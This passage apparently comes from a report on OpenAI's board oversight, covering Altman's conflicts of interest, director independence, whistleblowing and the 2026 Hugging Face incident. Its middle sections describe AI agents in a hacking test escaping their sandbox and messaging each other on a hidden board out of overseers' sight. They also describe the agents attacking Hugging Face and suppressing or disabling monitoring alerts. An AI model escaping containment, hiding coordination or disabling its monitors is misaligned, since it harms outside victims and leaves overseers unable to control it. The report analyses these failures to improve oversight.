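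A check of OpenAI's own contracts would miss some of the reported conflicts. While SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, Altman asked it to join a funding round for Helion, according to a person the Journal cited. OpenAI was not part of that round. SoftBank had a reason to please OpenAI's chief executive, though it may also have liked Helion on its merits.

Altman also proposed that OpenAI buy or take control of the rocket maker Stoke Space, in which his family office held shares. The Journal's article was the first public report of that holding, although the board may have known about it earlier. Altman sits on the board of Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface start-up that OpenAI is funding. His spokesperson says he owns no equity in the company, so a questionnaire limited to shareholdings would leave out Merge Labs, as it might have left out the Startup Fund.

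The trial also revealed that Brockman, OpenAI's president, holds stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund. The House Oversight Committee (2026) mentioned this in a letter to Altman. When one executive recuses himself, a colleague usually takes over, but a colleague who shares in his investments is a poor substitute because he has a similar conflict of interest.

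### What the boards were told

Some of the directors who dismissed Altman thought his disclosures were not detailed enough to show how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals, the Journal reported. They did know about some of his interests. His investment in Helion was publicly known, and by his own account he had discussed the company with the board in 2022. Their stronger complaint is that they had no complete list of his holdings. He had hundreds, and knowing about the most famous one did not help them much in assessing the others.

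Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" in 2023 but that he was "not trying to deceive the board", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). His denial is believable for any single start-up he did not mention, but less so for a fund with OpenAI's name on it.

After Altman's return, the new board set up an audit committee to review conflicts and adopted a stronger policy, but did not publish the details. Bret Taylor, the chair, testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his outside interests, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*. This is good evidence that Altman tells the present board a lot, but not that he tells it everything, because a director can't notice that a list omits an investment he has never heard of. Taylor could know the list was complete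 only if someone had checked it against another source, such as Altman's tax returns or his family office's accounts.

Outsiders have started asking for the same information. In a letter, the House committee requested a briefing and OpenAI's documents on conflicts going back to 2015, with a deadline of 22 May 2026. OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Los Angeles Times' questions about the letter (*Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI’s Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts*, 2026). Ten Republican attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine the matter before OpenAI sold shares to the public. These requests are not findings, and they have a political side. The committee's chairman, James Comer, had supported Musk's cost-cutting work in government.

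A stock market listing would bring more disclosure than the letters, since a company going public has to describe its dealings with its own executives. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, and Chang's *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (2026) predicted closer scrutiny of such dealings as a result. But OpenAI had delayed the listing by November, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), so investors and the public will probably wait longer for those details.

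### Directors who are also customers

The outside directors who review Altman's conflicts have commercial ties of their own. David Vélez runs Nubank and Robin Vince runs BNY, and OpenAI's website profiles both companies as customers. Not For Private Gain argues that these relationships may create conflicts of interest. It also notes that Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, that D'Angelo's Quora is a major customer through its Poe platform, and that Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.

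These ties are public, so nobody has to rely on the directors to disclose them. But outsiders don't know how large the contracts are or why the board thinks they are harmless.

The two appointments have a reasonable defence. Nubank and BNY are large companies, and neither chief executive's career is likely to depend on a software contract. The New York Stock Exchange's independence test for listed companies disqualifies a director whose employer's yearly payments to the company exceed the greater of $1 million or 2 per cent of the employer's revenue. BNY had revenue of more than $18 billion in 2024, so it could pay OpenAI $360 million a year and Vince would still pass. A director whose staff use the product every day also hears about its faults from people who don't work for Altman. D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 even though his company used OpenAI's models.

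But the stock exchange's test is designed to protect shareholders, while a mission board needs directors who are willing to hold back a product. Customers generally want the newest model early and without interruption. A chief executive who has built his bank's systems around OpenAI's models would find a long delay expensive, even if the bank paid OpenAI little. He might also value early access or favourable terms, which Altman's staff can grant. Vélez and Vince therefore each have good reason to tell the Safety and Security Committee what their companies stand to gain from a launch, though none of this shows that either would put his company first.

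### The 2025 agreement with California

In October 2025 the California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI signed a memorandum that contains most of the public rules on conflicts of interest at the company. A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers and must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment".

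This standard is demanding because it covers any relationship that could affect a director's judgment. But OpenAI Group's own board decides whether a director meets it, since the test applies "in the determination of the PBC Board". That board has nine members, so five must be independent. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the nine, including Altman, have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Only three have no such ties, so the board has to treat at least two directors who do as independent. Directors with ties also take part in deciding whether such ties compromise independence.

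*Not For Private Gain* calls the Group "potentially noncompliant" with this clause, but accepts that it complies if independence only means not working for OpenAI. The agreement seems to support a broader meaning, because it mentions interests and relationships separately from employment. Whether a particular contract "could compromise" a director is a matter of opinion, and the board may have good reasons that it has not published.

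The agreement also requires "robust corporate governance guidelines and conflict of interest policies" and three committees made up only of independent directors, including one for audit and risk. It does not require OpenAI to publish the policies or explain how it checks what executives report. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committees existed or of who sat on them.

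Several other clauses address the overlap between the two boards. The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to amend its governance guidelines, though mostly the same people would request and grant it. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training, provided by the Group's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers, on their duties to each. The Foundation had until late October 2026 to have a second director, besides Kolter, who serves only on its board, and Christiano's appointment appears to satisfy this requirement.

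Kolter's position gives him some access to conflict disclosures. His observer rights cover the Group's committees, so he could attend when the audit committee discusses an executive's investments. He is also entitled to the information regularly shared with the Group's board. But these rights would not help him learn about an undisclosed stake before the others at those meetings.

The attorney general, too, was "expressly and solely relying upon" OpenAI's information and representations, according to the memorandum. His decision not to object was conditional on OpenAI having omitted no material facts, so he could reconsider if he later learned of an important undisclosed conflict.

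## Safety incidents that managers did not recognise or pass on

The executives running a company may know as little about a safety incident as its board does. In the summer of 2026, several groups of OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble with its AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools. The company took eight weeks from the first sighting to understand what was happening. If the chief executive had not heard about the signs either, he could not have told the directors about them, however candid he was.

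### Undetected, unrecognised and stalled warnings

A board may not learn of a serious event inside a lab for three reasons. Neither staff nor monitoring software may detect it. Someone may notice it but not see its importance. Or someone may see its importance and tell a manager, who disagrees or puts the matter off.

In the earlier hypothetical, a model switched off its own log in 3 runs out of 100. If the engineer never compares the logs with what the model did, the event goes undetected. If she notices it but files it as a glitch, it is unrecognised. If she tells her manager that the launch should wait, and he leaves this out of his weekly summary, her warning has stalled. He may have left it out because he thinks she is wrong, rather than to conceal it.

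Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has 100 serious events in a year. Staff detect 70 of them and recognise the importance of 42, and managers report 34 to the board. If every manager were perfectly candid, the board would hear about 42. It would still miss the other 58, because staff either did not detect them or did not recognise their importance.

Better questions from directors are also of limited use when staff have not recognised a problem. Asking the chief executive an open question about reasons to delay a launch works well for drawing out a warning that he received but did not pass on. But if an engineer recorded a warning sign as a glitch, the chief executive can truthfully say that he knows of no reason to delay. The reporting system that directors are expected to set up under Delaware law can also pass on only what staff have noticed and understood.

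### From the first messages to the attack

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack by giving them a set of tasks called ExploitGym, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. It runs such tests in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. The agents could still fetch software from a shared internal server. In May 2026, agents in training runs began leaving messages for each other on that server, and later used it to reach the internet. In July, agents taking the ExploitGym test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

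The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. The last column covers the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI noticed | Public record of the SSC being told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message on the shared server | Nobody, as far as is known | None |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet | An internal team, which also sees message-board activity | None |
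| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious network activity | On-call responders, who let the test continue | None |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the server | Incident responders and the leaders in charge of them | None |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests | Staff running the tests | None |
| 8–13 July | Agents regain internet access and attack Hugging Face | Nobody, as far as is known | None |
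| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, and OpenAI contacts it as a customer | Staff who do not yet suspect their own agents | None |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity on OpenAI's network | Security responders | None |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack | Responders, who report to executives during the response | None |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public | OpenAI says it is briefing the SSC regularly |
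| 24 July | OpenAI comments on its review | The public | A spokesperson says the SSC is overseeing the review |
| 28 July | OpenAI updates its disclosure | The public | OpenAI says it will take the finished review to the SSC |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | The public | The report describes the SSC's oversight role but gives no dates |

One team at OpenAI knew about the internet access as far back as late May. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, write that OpenAI knew, but the company has not named the team or said whom it told, so the knowledge may have gone no further than a few researchers.

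The decision of 27 June is the clearest example of an unrecognised warning. The responders traced the alert to agents that were using the server as an improvised message board and to move through the network, which Axios also reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The responders had most of the important facts but advised that the test did not need to stop. The mistake may have been natural, because an alarm about hacking is easy to dismiss during a test of hacking. It is hard to judge without knowing their reasoning, and Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that OpenAI's report includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning.

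Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed. Their own on-call staff had identified it on 27 June, and another team had seen activity on it in May. The information was therefore lost well below the chief executive, long before anyone would have written a board paper.

The leaders found that someone or something had taken over the server. They treated this as a security flaw, and the repairs were sensible. Staff rebuilt the server, blocked the route the agents had used to take it over and removed a shared password-like credential. The rebuild also happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet and had set up a new board.

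For the next eleven days nobody at OpenAI noticed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had software that flags signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to find out whether its own data was safe.

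Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their review is good independent evidence about the agents, but it does not test OpenAI's account of who knew what. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July. The review did not cover the earlier training incidents or the company's own investigation, and the three researchers did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. The account of what staff noticed in May and June therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

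That account is fairly unflattering to OpenAI, which is some reason to believe it. In its technical report of 26 August, the company conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It came closer to admitting fault in a blog post the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), where it wrote that the signals "should have" done so and that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident.

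### What the safety committee is known to have heard

The earliest public evidence that the SSC knew anything is the disclosure of 21 July, in which OpenAI (2026) said it was regularly briefing the committee on new restrictions in its research systems and their effects. The briefings must have begun by then, but OpenAI has not said when, or whether they covered the signs that staff had seen in May, June and early July. On 24 July, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review.

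There is no public record of anyone telling the SSC about the agents before 21 July. Someone may have done so, because the committee does not publish its minutes and a member could have been told in an unrecorded phone call. Not For Private Gain wrote in September that it did not know whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures to contain the agents.

On OpenAI's account, though, the committee seems unlikely to have had early notice. Leaders who did not know about the message board could not have reported it. The committee's best-known power is to halt a release, and a release review is an obvious occasion for its members to learn about a model. The model behind most of the attack would never have had such a review, because it was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The members are part-time, with no known dedicated staff, so they were unlikely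 to come across the model on their own.

OpenAI has since changed its procedures so that staff responding to the most severe automated alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Under that rule, the on-call staff of 27 June might have had to justify letting the test continue. The company is also writing rules on which warnings staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who may stop or restart a test. These changes directly address unrecognised warnings, but none of the four changes to incident response in the technical report specifies when the SSC must be told about an incident. Boeing, by comparison, aimed to tell its directors about significant safety incidents within 24 hours.

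### The employees who warned executives

The New York Times, in an article republished by DT Next, reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the attack with concerns that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the employees, the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the company added no security measures.

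The Times saw messages in which the employees raised these concerns, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously. Two employees said that other workers' questions about monitoring had received a similar response for months. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety issues, but he acknowledged "a need to move faster". The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as its article discloses.

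If the account is accurate, this is a stalled warning, and a more troubling failure than the mistake of 27 June. The executives had a written statement of the problem from people who understood it, and the attack later went unnoticed partly because monitoring software was not running. But the warning was general. Staff at a fast-growing company probably complain about thin monitoring fairly often, and the complaints that are not followed by an incident go unreported. The executives may have weighed the risk and got it wrong. Even so, accepting less monitoring to meet a launch date is a choice between safety and commercial speed, and the SSC exists to oversee such choices. The public record does not show whether anyone told the SSC about this one.

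Employees also told the Times that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. Neither Brockman nor Stuckey sits on the Foundation's board or the Group's. If the employees are right, Altman, the only executive who is a director, may know less about security than these two colleagues. Directors who rely on him could be poorly informed even if he tells them everything he knows.

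Outsiders also had trouble getting warnings through. In September, the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, reported a flaw that could expose a user's entire chat history on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle, who works there, said the report stalled in the official programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. They responded quickly, and OpenAI fixed the flaw. Their response is encouraging, but most people who have a warning to report lack personal contacts at OpenAI.

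### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or many people. OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot", and Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable", according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

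In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, broke its own internal policies, and "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. The difference between ignoring and missing signs matters to a board because managers who ignored them had something to tell the directors, whereas staff who missed them did not. OpenAI's account of late June and early July is consistent with missing the signs, and the employees' account of their emails is consistent with ignoring them. The complaint's introduction refers to the Foundation and the Group together as "OpenAI", so it does not separate what directors knew from what staff knew.

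Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, however, the company discovered the attack through its own monitoring alert of 19 July and a subsequent investigation, during which it approached Hugging Face. In both versions, OpenAI knew nothing of the attack until days after it had ended. The difference matters for judging OpenAI's monitoring, because in Bonta's version the company found out only through the victim.

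Bonta also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. They may range from trivial to serious. Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give his office detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. He says it responded to subpoenas with mostly public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. An attorney general has more leverage than an outside director because he can go to court to enforce a subpoena. If he still can't get the details, the company probably guards them closely, although it may share far more with its board than with an opponent in court.

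California's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A board that relies on alert counts could therefore miss the worst events even if executives honestly reported every recorded alert.

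OpenAI disputes Bonta's account. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported Pusateri as saying that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem since the attack, and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He promised to keep working with the attorney general's office. His point about other labs has some merit, because Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed escapes of their own, but it is not a response to the claim about withheld information.

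As of 17 November, no court had ruled on any of the allegations. Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant.

Bonta also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' role on the day it made the connection, but IBTimes UK does not report when OpenAI learned of the Australian access or when it informed the government, so the length of any delay is unclear. If OpenAI discovered the access only in a later review of old records, it had failed to detect it until then. Any delay after the discovery was a decision by managers, and a director would want to know who made it and why, especially if the data concerned people's health.

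### Whether an informed board would have acted differently

The restart of 7 July is the best test, because OpenAI had stopped the compromised server and somebody had to decide that the tests could resume. If the leaders had emailed Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, on 6 July with what they knew that day, they would have told him roughly that agents in a hacking test had taken over an internal server, staff had fixed the flaw and testing would resume the next day. He would probably have accepted that, as most experts would.

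A fuller email would have alarmed Kolter much more. It would have added that agents meant to work alone had been exchanging messages for weeks, and that some had reached the internet. Kolter might then have asked whether anyone was monitoring the agents' reasoning during the tests. No one was, and if told so, he could have asked OpenAI to switch the monitors on before restarting.

But nobody in charge of the response knew about the message board, so none of them could have written the fuller email. The company would have had to inform its own managers before it could inform the SSC. Managers who had put the facts together might well have kept the tests switched off themselves, and telling the board would then have added little. Better information for directors would probably have made more difference in the case of the employees' emails. If the Times is right, some executives knew about the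 employees' concern and preferred speed, and a director with a duty to put the mission first could have overruled them.

Monitoring also might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is the company's own estimate, made afterwards, and the current system may be better than the one it had in July. Staff also might not have acted on an alert, since those who received one on 27 June let the test run.

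Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial supports the view that the SSC acts when it has information. According to Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. Those decisions concerned releases, which come with a review and a date. It is less clear whether the committee could have stopped an internal test, because OpenAI has not published the full scope of the committee's powers. Under the 2025 agreements, the committee oversees safety practices in both developing and deploying models, so it could at least have asked hard questions about the test.

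OpenAI's later conduct is weak evidence about whether informing directors makes a difference. The SSC was receiving briefings by late July, but these did not prevent further escapes. In September another agent got past the new safeguards and reached the internet, and a review found earlier cases that nobody had detected. OpenAI did respond more cautiously, pausing training of its most advanced models and cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But by then executives were also under pressure from regulators and the press, and the public record does not show whether the directors were involved in either decision.

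The company holds better evidence. The SSC's papers and minutes from May to July would show what its members heard and asked. The on-call notes from 27 June would show whether the responders considered telling anyone senior, and the record of the restart would show who approved it. The executives' replies to the two employees would show whether anyone suggested taking the question to a director.

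The 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI has reported would allow a broader test. An investigator could record how soon, if ever, the SSC heard about each one, and compare what the company did next. Managers are more likely to report the worst incidents, which would lead to stronger action anyway, so the most informative comparison would be between incidents of similar severity that reached the committee within days and those that did not. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to explain how it kept the SSC informed as the incidents came to light, and what the committee did in response. It wants the answers in the first annual report on the company's mission, which the 2025 agreements require OpenAI to publish.

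## Reports from employees that bypass the chief executive

The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about weak monitoring before the Hugging Face attack could also have written to a director, but there is no public sign that they did. A letter would have given the board information that no executive had selected or summarized, though the directors would have had to decide how much to trust the two employees.

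### What an employee can tell a director

The board in the earlier six-step example learned of about 53 per cent of important findings. Suppose that an employee who sees an important finding get lost on its way up writes to a director three times in ten, and that the director understands the report nine times in ten. The board then learns of about 63 per cent. If employees are frightened and write only one time in ten, the figure is 56 per cent. These numbers are invented too, but a direct line helps only if employees are willing to use it.

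Even a very short letter can be useful. If one sentence told the lawyer on the hypothetical board which test to ask about, she could use her legal right to see the report. The professor would learn that the model itself had switched off the log. The banker would gain least, because he would have two explanations of the same result and no good way to choose between them.

Executives may also behave differently if they know that employees talk to directors. In the disclosure model, when a result existed nine times in ten, the executive hid every score below 0.24. If an employee tells the board about a hidden result with probability q, the equation for his threshold x becomes

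p(1 − q)·x²/2 + (1 − p)·x − (1 − p)/2 = 0

With q at 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.30. The executive hides more because directors find silence more reassuring when employees have not reported anything either. The board is still better off, since it misses an existing result in 13 per cent of cases instead of 22 per cent. The model leaves out punishment for concealment, and a real executive who feared dismissal would probably hide less than this one.

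Employees have their own interests. An engineer may want more staff for her team or may resent a manager who passed her over. She may also sincerely report a problem without knowing that another team fixed it last week. A grudge doesn't make her wrong, but directors who rarely visit the company will struggle to judge how much it has affected her account.

### The Sutskever memos

OpenAI's outside directors faced this problem in autumn 2023. According to Fortune (2026), Toner testified that a starting point for Altman's removal was Ilya Sutskever reaching out to confide his concerns. In a sworn deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but had thought it impossible until several departures left the board without a majority obviously friendly to Altman.

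After some discussions, one or more of the outside directors, most likely Adam D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. Sutskever sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo in a disappearing email. He withheld it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Altman has since testified that he believes he is honest. Sutskever also sent the board a memo critical of Greg Brockman.

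Most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. In recorded testimony that the jury saw in May 2026, she said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said he had at times been deceptive with her and had undermined her in her job. But Khaleej Times reported that she also said she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed board members to justify his dismissal more fully.

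Murati supplied much of the evidence for dismissing Altman, a decision she says she did not want. Sutskever, using largely the same material, thought dismissal was the right response. Directors who accept an informant's facts still have to decide what to do about them, as this disagreement between the two people closest to the facts shows.

The directors, who had depended on Altman for most of what they knew, now depended heavily on two of his senior colleagues, both of whom had complaints about how he had treated them. The memo included allegations that Altman had told Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how he would run the company, and allegations of retaliation against Murati for her feedback. These complaints don't disqualify either of them as sources, since a chief executive's colleagues are usually the people who know how he treats them.

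The bigger difficulty is that Sutskever and Murati were not independent sources. Sutskever had learned some of what he told the directors from Murati, so on those points they had only one source. Suppose a director sees a 25 per cent chance that an accusation is true, and thinks a senior insider is three times as likely to make it if it is true than if it is false. One insider's accusation raises the chance to 50 per cent. A second insider with separate knowledge would raise it to 75 per cent, but one who is repeating the first leaves it at 50.

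### What Sutskever had checked

Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, went through the memo with Sutskever item by item. He had written that Altman lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, the company's lawyer, thought of a safety review for GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the Deployment Safety Board. He realised in hindsight that he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed a review.

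Murati passed on to Sutskever a claim about why Altman left his earlier job at Y Combinator. She had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. She also made a claim about Brockman's departure from the payments company Stripe, and Sutskever did not ask Brockman about it. He did not speak to Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between Murati and Altman. He said it had not occurred to him to speak to the people he named, and that he had fully believed what Murati told him.

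In the memo he suggested that the directors might talk to two colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone had done so, and he recalled no discussion with other directors about interviewing the people in the memo. The outside directors may have made inquiries he never heard about, but extensive ones are unlikely, because WilmerHale found that they acted without a full inquiry.

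Sutskever testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but that he had learned no facts that changed his view. His testimony is good evidence that he checked the memo poorly, but not that its claims were false. The item about GPT-4 Turbo is better supported now than when the directors read it, because Murati has since confirmed it under oath.

The screenshots deserved more weight than Sutskever's summaries, though less than the directors may have thought. A genuine screenshot proves that someone wrote a message, but it leaves out what the sender said before and after it or in person. Murati chose which messages to give Sutskever, and he chose which to include. The material for this decision therefore came through Altman's critics, whereas Altman had previously selected much of what the directors saw.

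Sutskever also badly misjudged the staff, even though he worked with them. He had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way, but almost all of them demanded Altman's return, and within days he supported it too. Toner and McCauley, whom he recalled dealing with infrequently in 2023, had little chance of correcting him.

### Acting quickly or investigating first

The outside directors had some reason to act quickly and in secret. They needed Sutskever's vote for a majority, and his loyalties could change. After Toner published her paper that October, he had supported asking her to leave the board. If Altman had learned of the discussions, he might have won Sutskever back or tried again to remove Toner. The informants were also vulnerable, because Murati reported to Altman and anyone who saw the screenshots could have guessed where they came from.

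The directors could hardly have checked 52 pages of accusations quietly, because each interview would have made a leak more likely. If each one had a 10 per cent chance of getting back to Altman, the chance that at least one did would have been 27 per cent after three interviews and 65 per cent after ten.

The directors needed to check only some of what they had been told. Sutskever was the chief scientist and a director, so he could probably have asked, without arousing much suspicion, whether GPT-4 Turbo had been through review. An outside lawyer could have interviewed Murati at length and separated what she had seen from what others had told her. The directors could also have asked her whether she would defend Altman's dismissal in public. She became interim chief executive and was soon pressing them for better reasons, so they either failed to ask or misread her answer.

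If OpenAI's board had investigated first, it could also have explained its decision better afterwards. The board could not easily publish the memo without exposing Murati, who was by then trying to hold the company together. A short written finding from a law firm would have let the board cite evidence without naming the person who supplied it. Staff might still have revolted, but they would have had more to respond to than one sentence about candour.

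Fear of a leak was a good reason to keep Altman uninformed for a week or two, but not to leave the main accusations unchecked. Sutskever himself came to think the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They had been pressing the company to preserve "monitorability", people's ability to follow an AI model's reasoning by reading the notes it writes as it works. At the time, OpenAI was investigating a leak to The Information, a technology news outlet, about a technique in its GPT-6 Astra model that reportedly made such notes less revealing.

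According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their messages on the app Signal to disappear. The company dismissed them a week later. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, though they can suggest that someone has something to hide. Sutskever had used a disappearing email to write to his own board.

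The researchers give different accounts of what OpenAI told them. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* quotes Korbak as saying that the only reason he was given was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator of the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says the company objected to how much he spoke to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its secrets, which he denies. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks Wang did wrong.

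In a statement on 9 October, which Financial Express printed, OpenAI's research leaders said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said it had also uncovered a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies it meant, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*. Outsiders can't test an accusation without details, though employers often have sound reasons to keep personnel matters private.

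The researchers addressed an open letter to OpenAI's board members, the SSC and two advisory bodies. They asked the company to bring in outside safety auditors as it had promised, preserve monitorability, let its researchers talk openly with outside experts, and set clear rules for such contacts. The letter was mainly for the directors, but no reply from the board or the SSC has become public. As far as outsiders can see, the answer came from managers, with the research leaders saying they agreed with the recommendations. No independent finding about the dismissals has become public either.

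At least one director may have known about the dispute beforehand. Balesni says he had discussed his proposal on monitorability with a board member and a senior executive. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes the three researchers as saying that their outside contacts took place "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". If these accounts are accurate, Balesni had direct access to the board, which the employees who emailed executives apparently lacked. However, the dispute may depend on particular messages, and a director who supports a proposal hasn't necessarily approved every message about it.

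The directors can settle much of this by reading the investigators' file, comparing the alleged breaches with the written policies and interviewing all three researchers. Any director who spoke to Balesni about the proposal is now a potential witness and should leave the review to others. In 2023 the board heard mostly from an executive's critics, and it would make the opposite mistake if it heard only from the managers who dismissed the researchers.

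The dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking up even if OpenAI was right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. His account is secondhand and he has a stake in the dispute, but the fear would be reasonable. As Understanding AI points out, a company that had retaliated against its critics would also deny it, so employees can learn little from OpenAI's denial.

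In an earlier case, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that the company fired him on a pretext because he took security concerns to the board. OpenAI's October statement contradicts him in general terms, as its research leaders wrote that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. An employee deciding whether to contact a director will probably have heard of both cases.

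### Hotlines and California's SB 53

Hotlines and published reporting policies are meant to spare employees from having to find a sympathetic director, but neither ensures that a report reaches the board. A hotline is a phone number or website, often run by an outside firm, that passes reports to the company's lawyers or compliance staff. A published policy lists what employees may report and to whom, and forbids retaliation.

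California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) bars AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports on the same subjects and send monthly updates to the person who made the report, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

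The act requires the company to share reports made through this channel, along with its responses, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share the report with that person. The board of a company that complies honestly would therefore no longer depend on someone like Sutskever to bring it this kind of warning.

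The duty is narrow because the act covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The act defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer could doubt that a model that switches off its log in 3 out of 100 runs meets that definition. Most of Murati's complaints about Altman's management would not meet it.

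Quarterly briefings can also come too late. On 26 May, an OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet. If a company briefs its directors on the last day of each calendar quarter, they would hear about a report filed that day five weeks later, on 30 June. They would not hear about a report filed on 4 July until 30 September, long after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. A company can tell its directors sooner, and it should do so when a report is serious.

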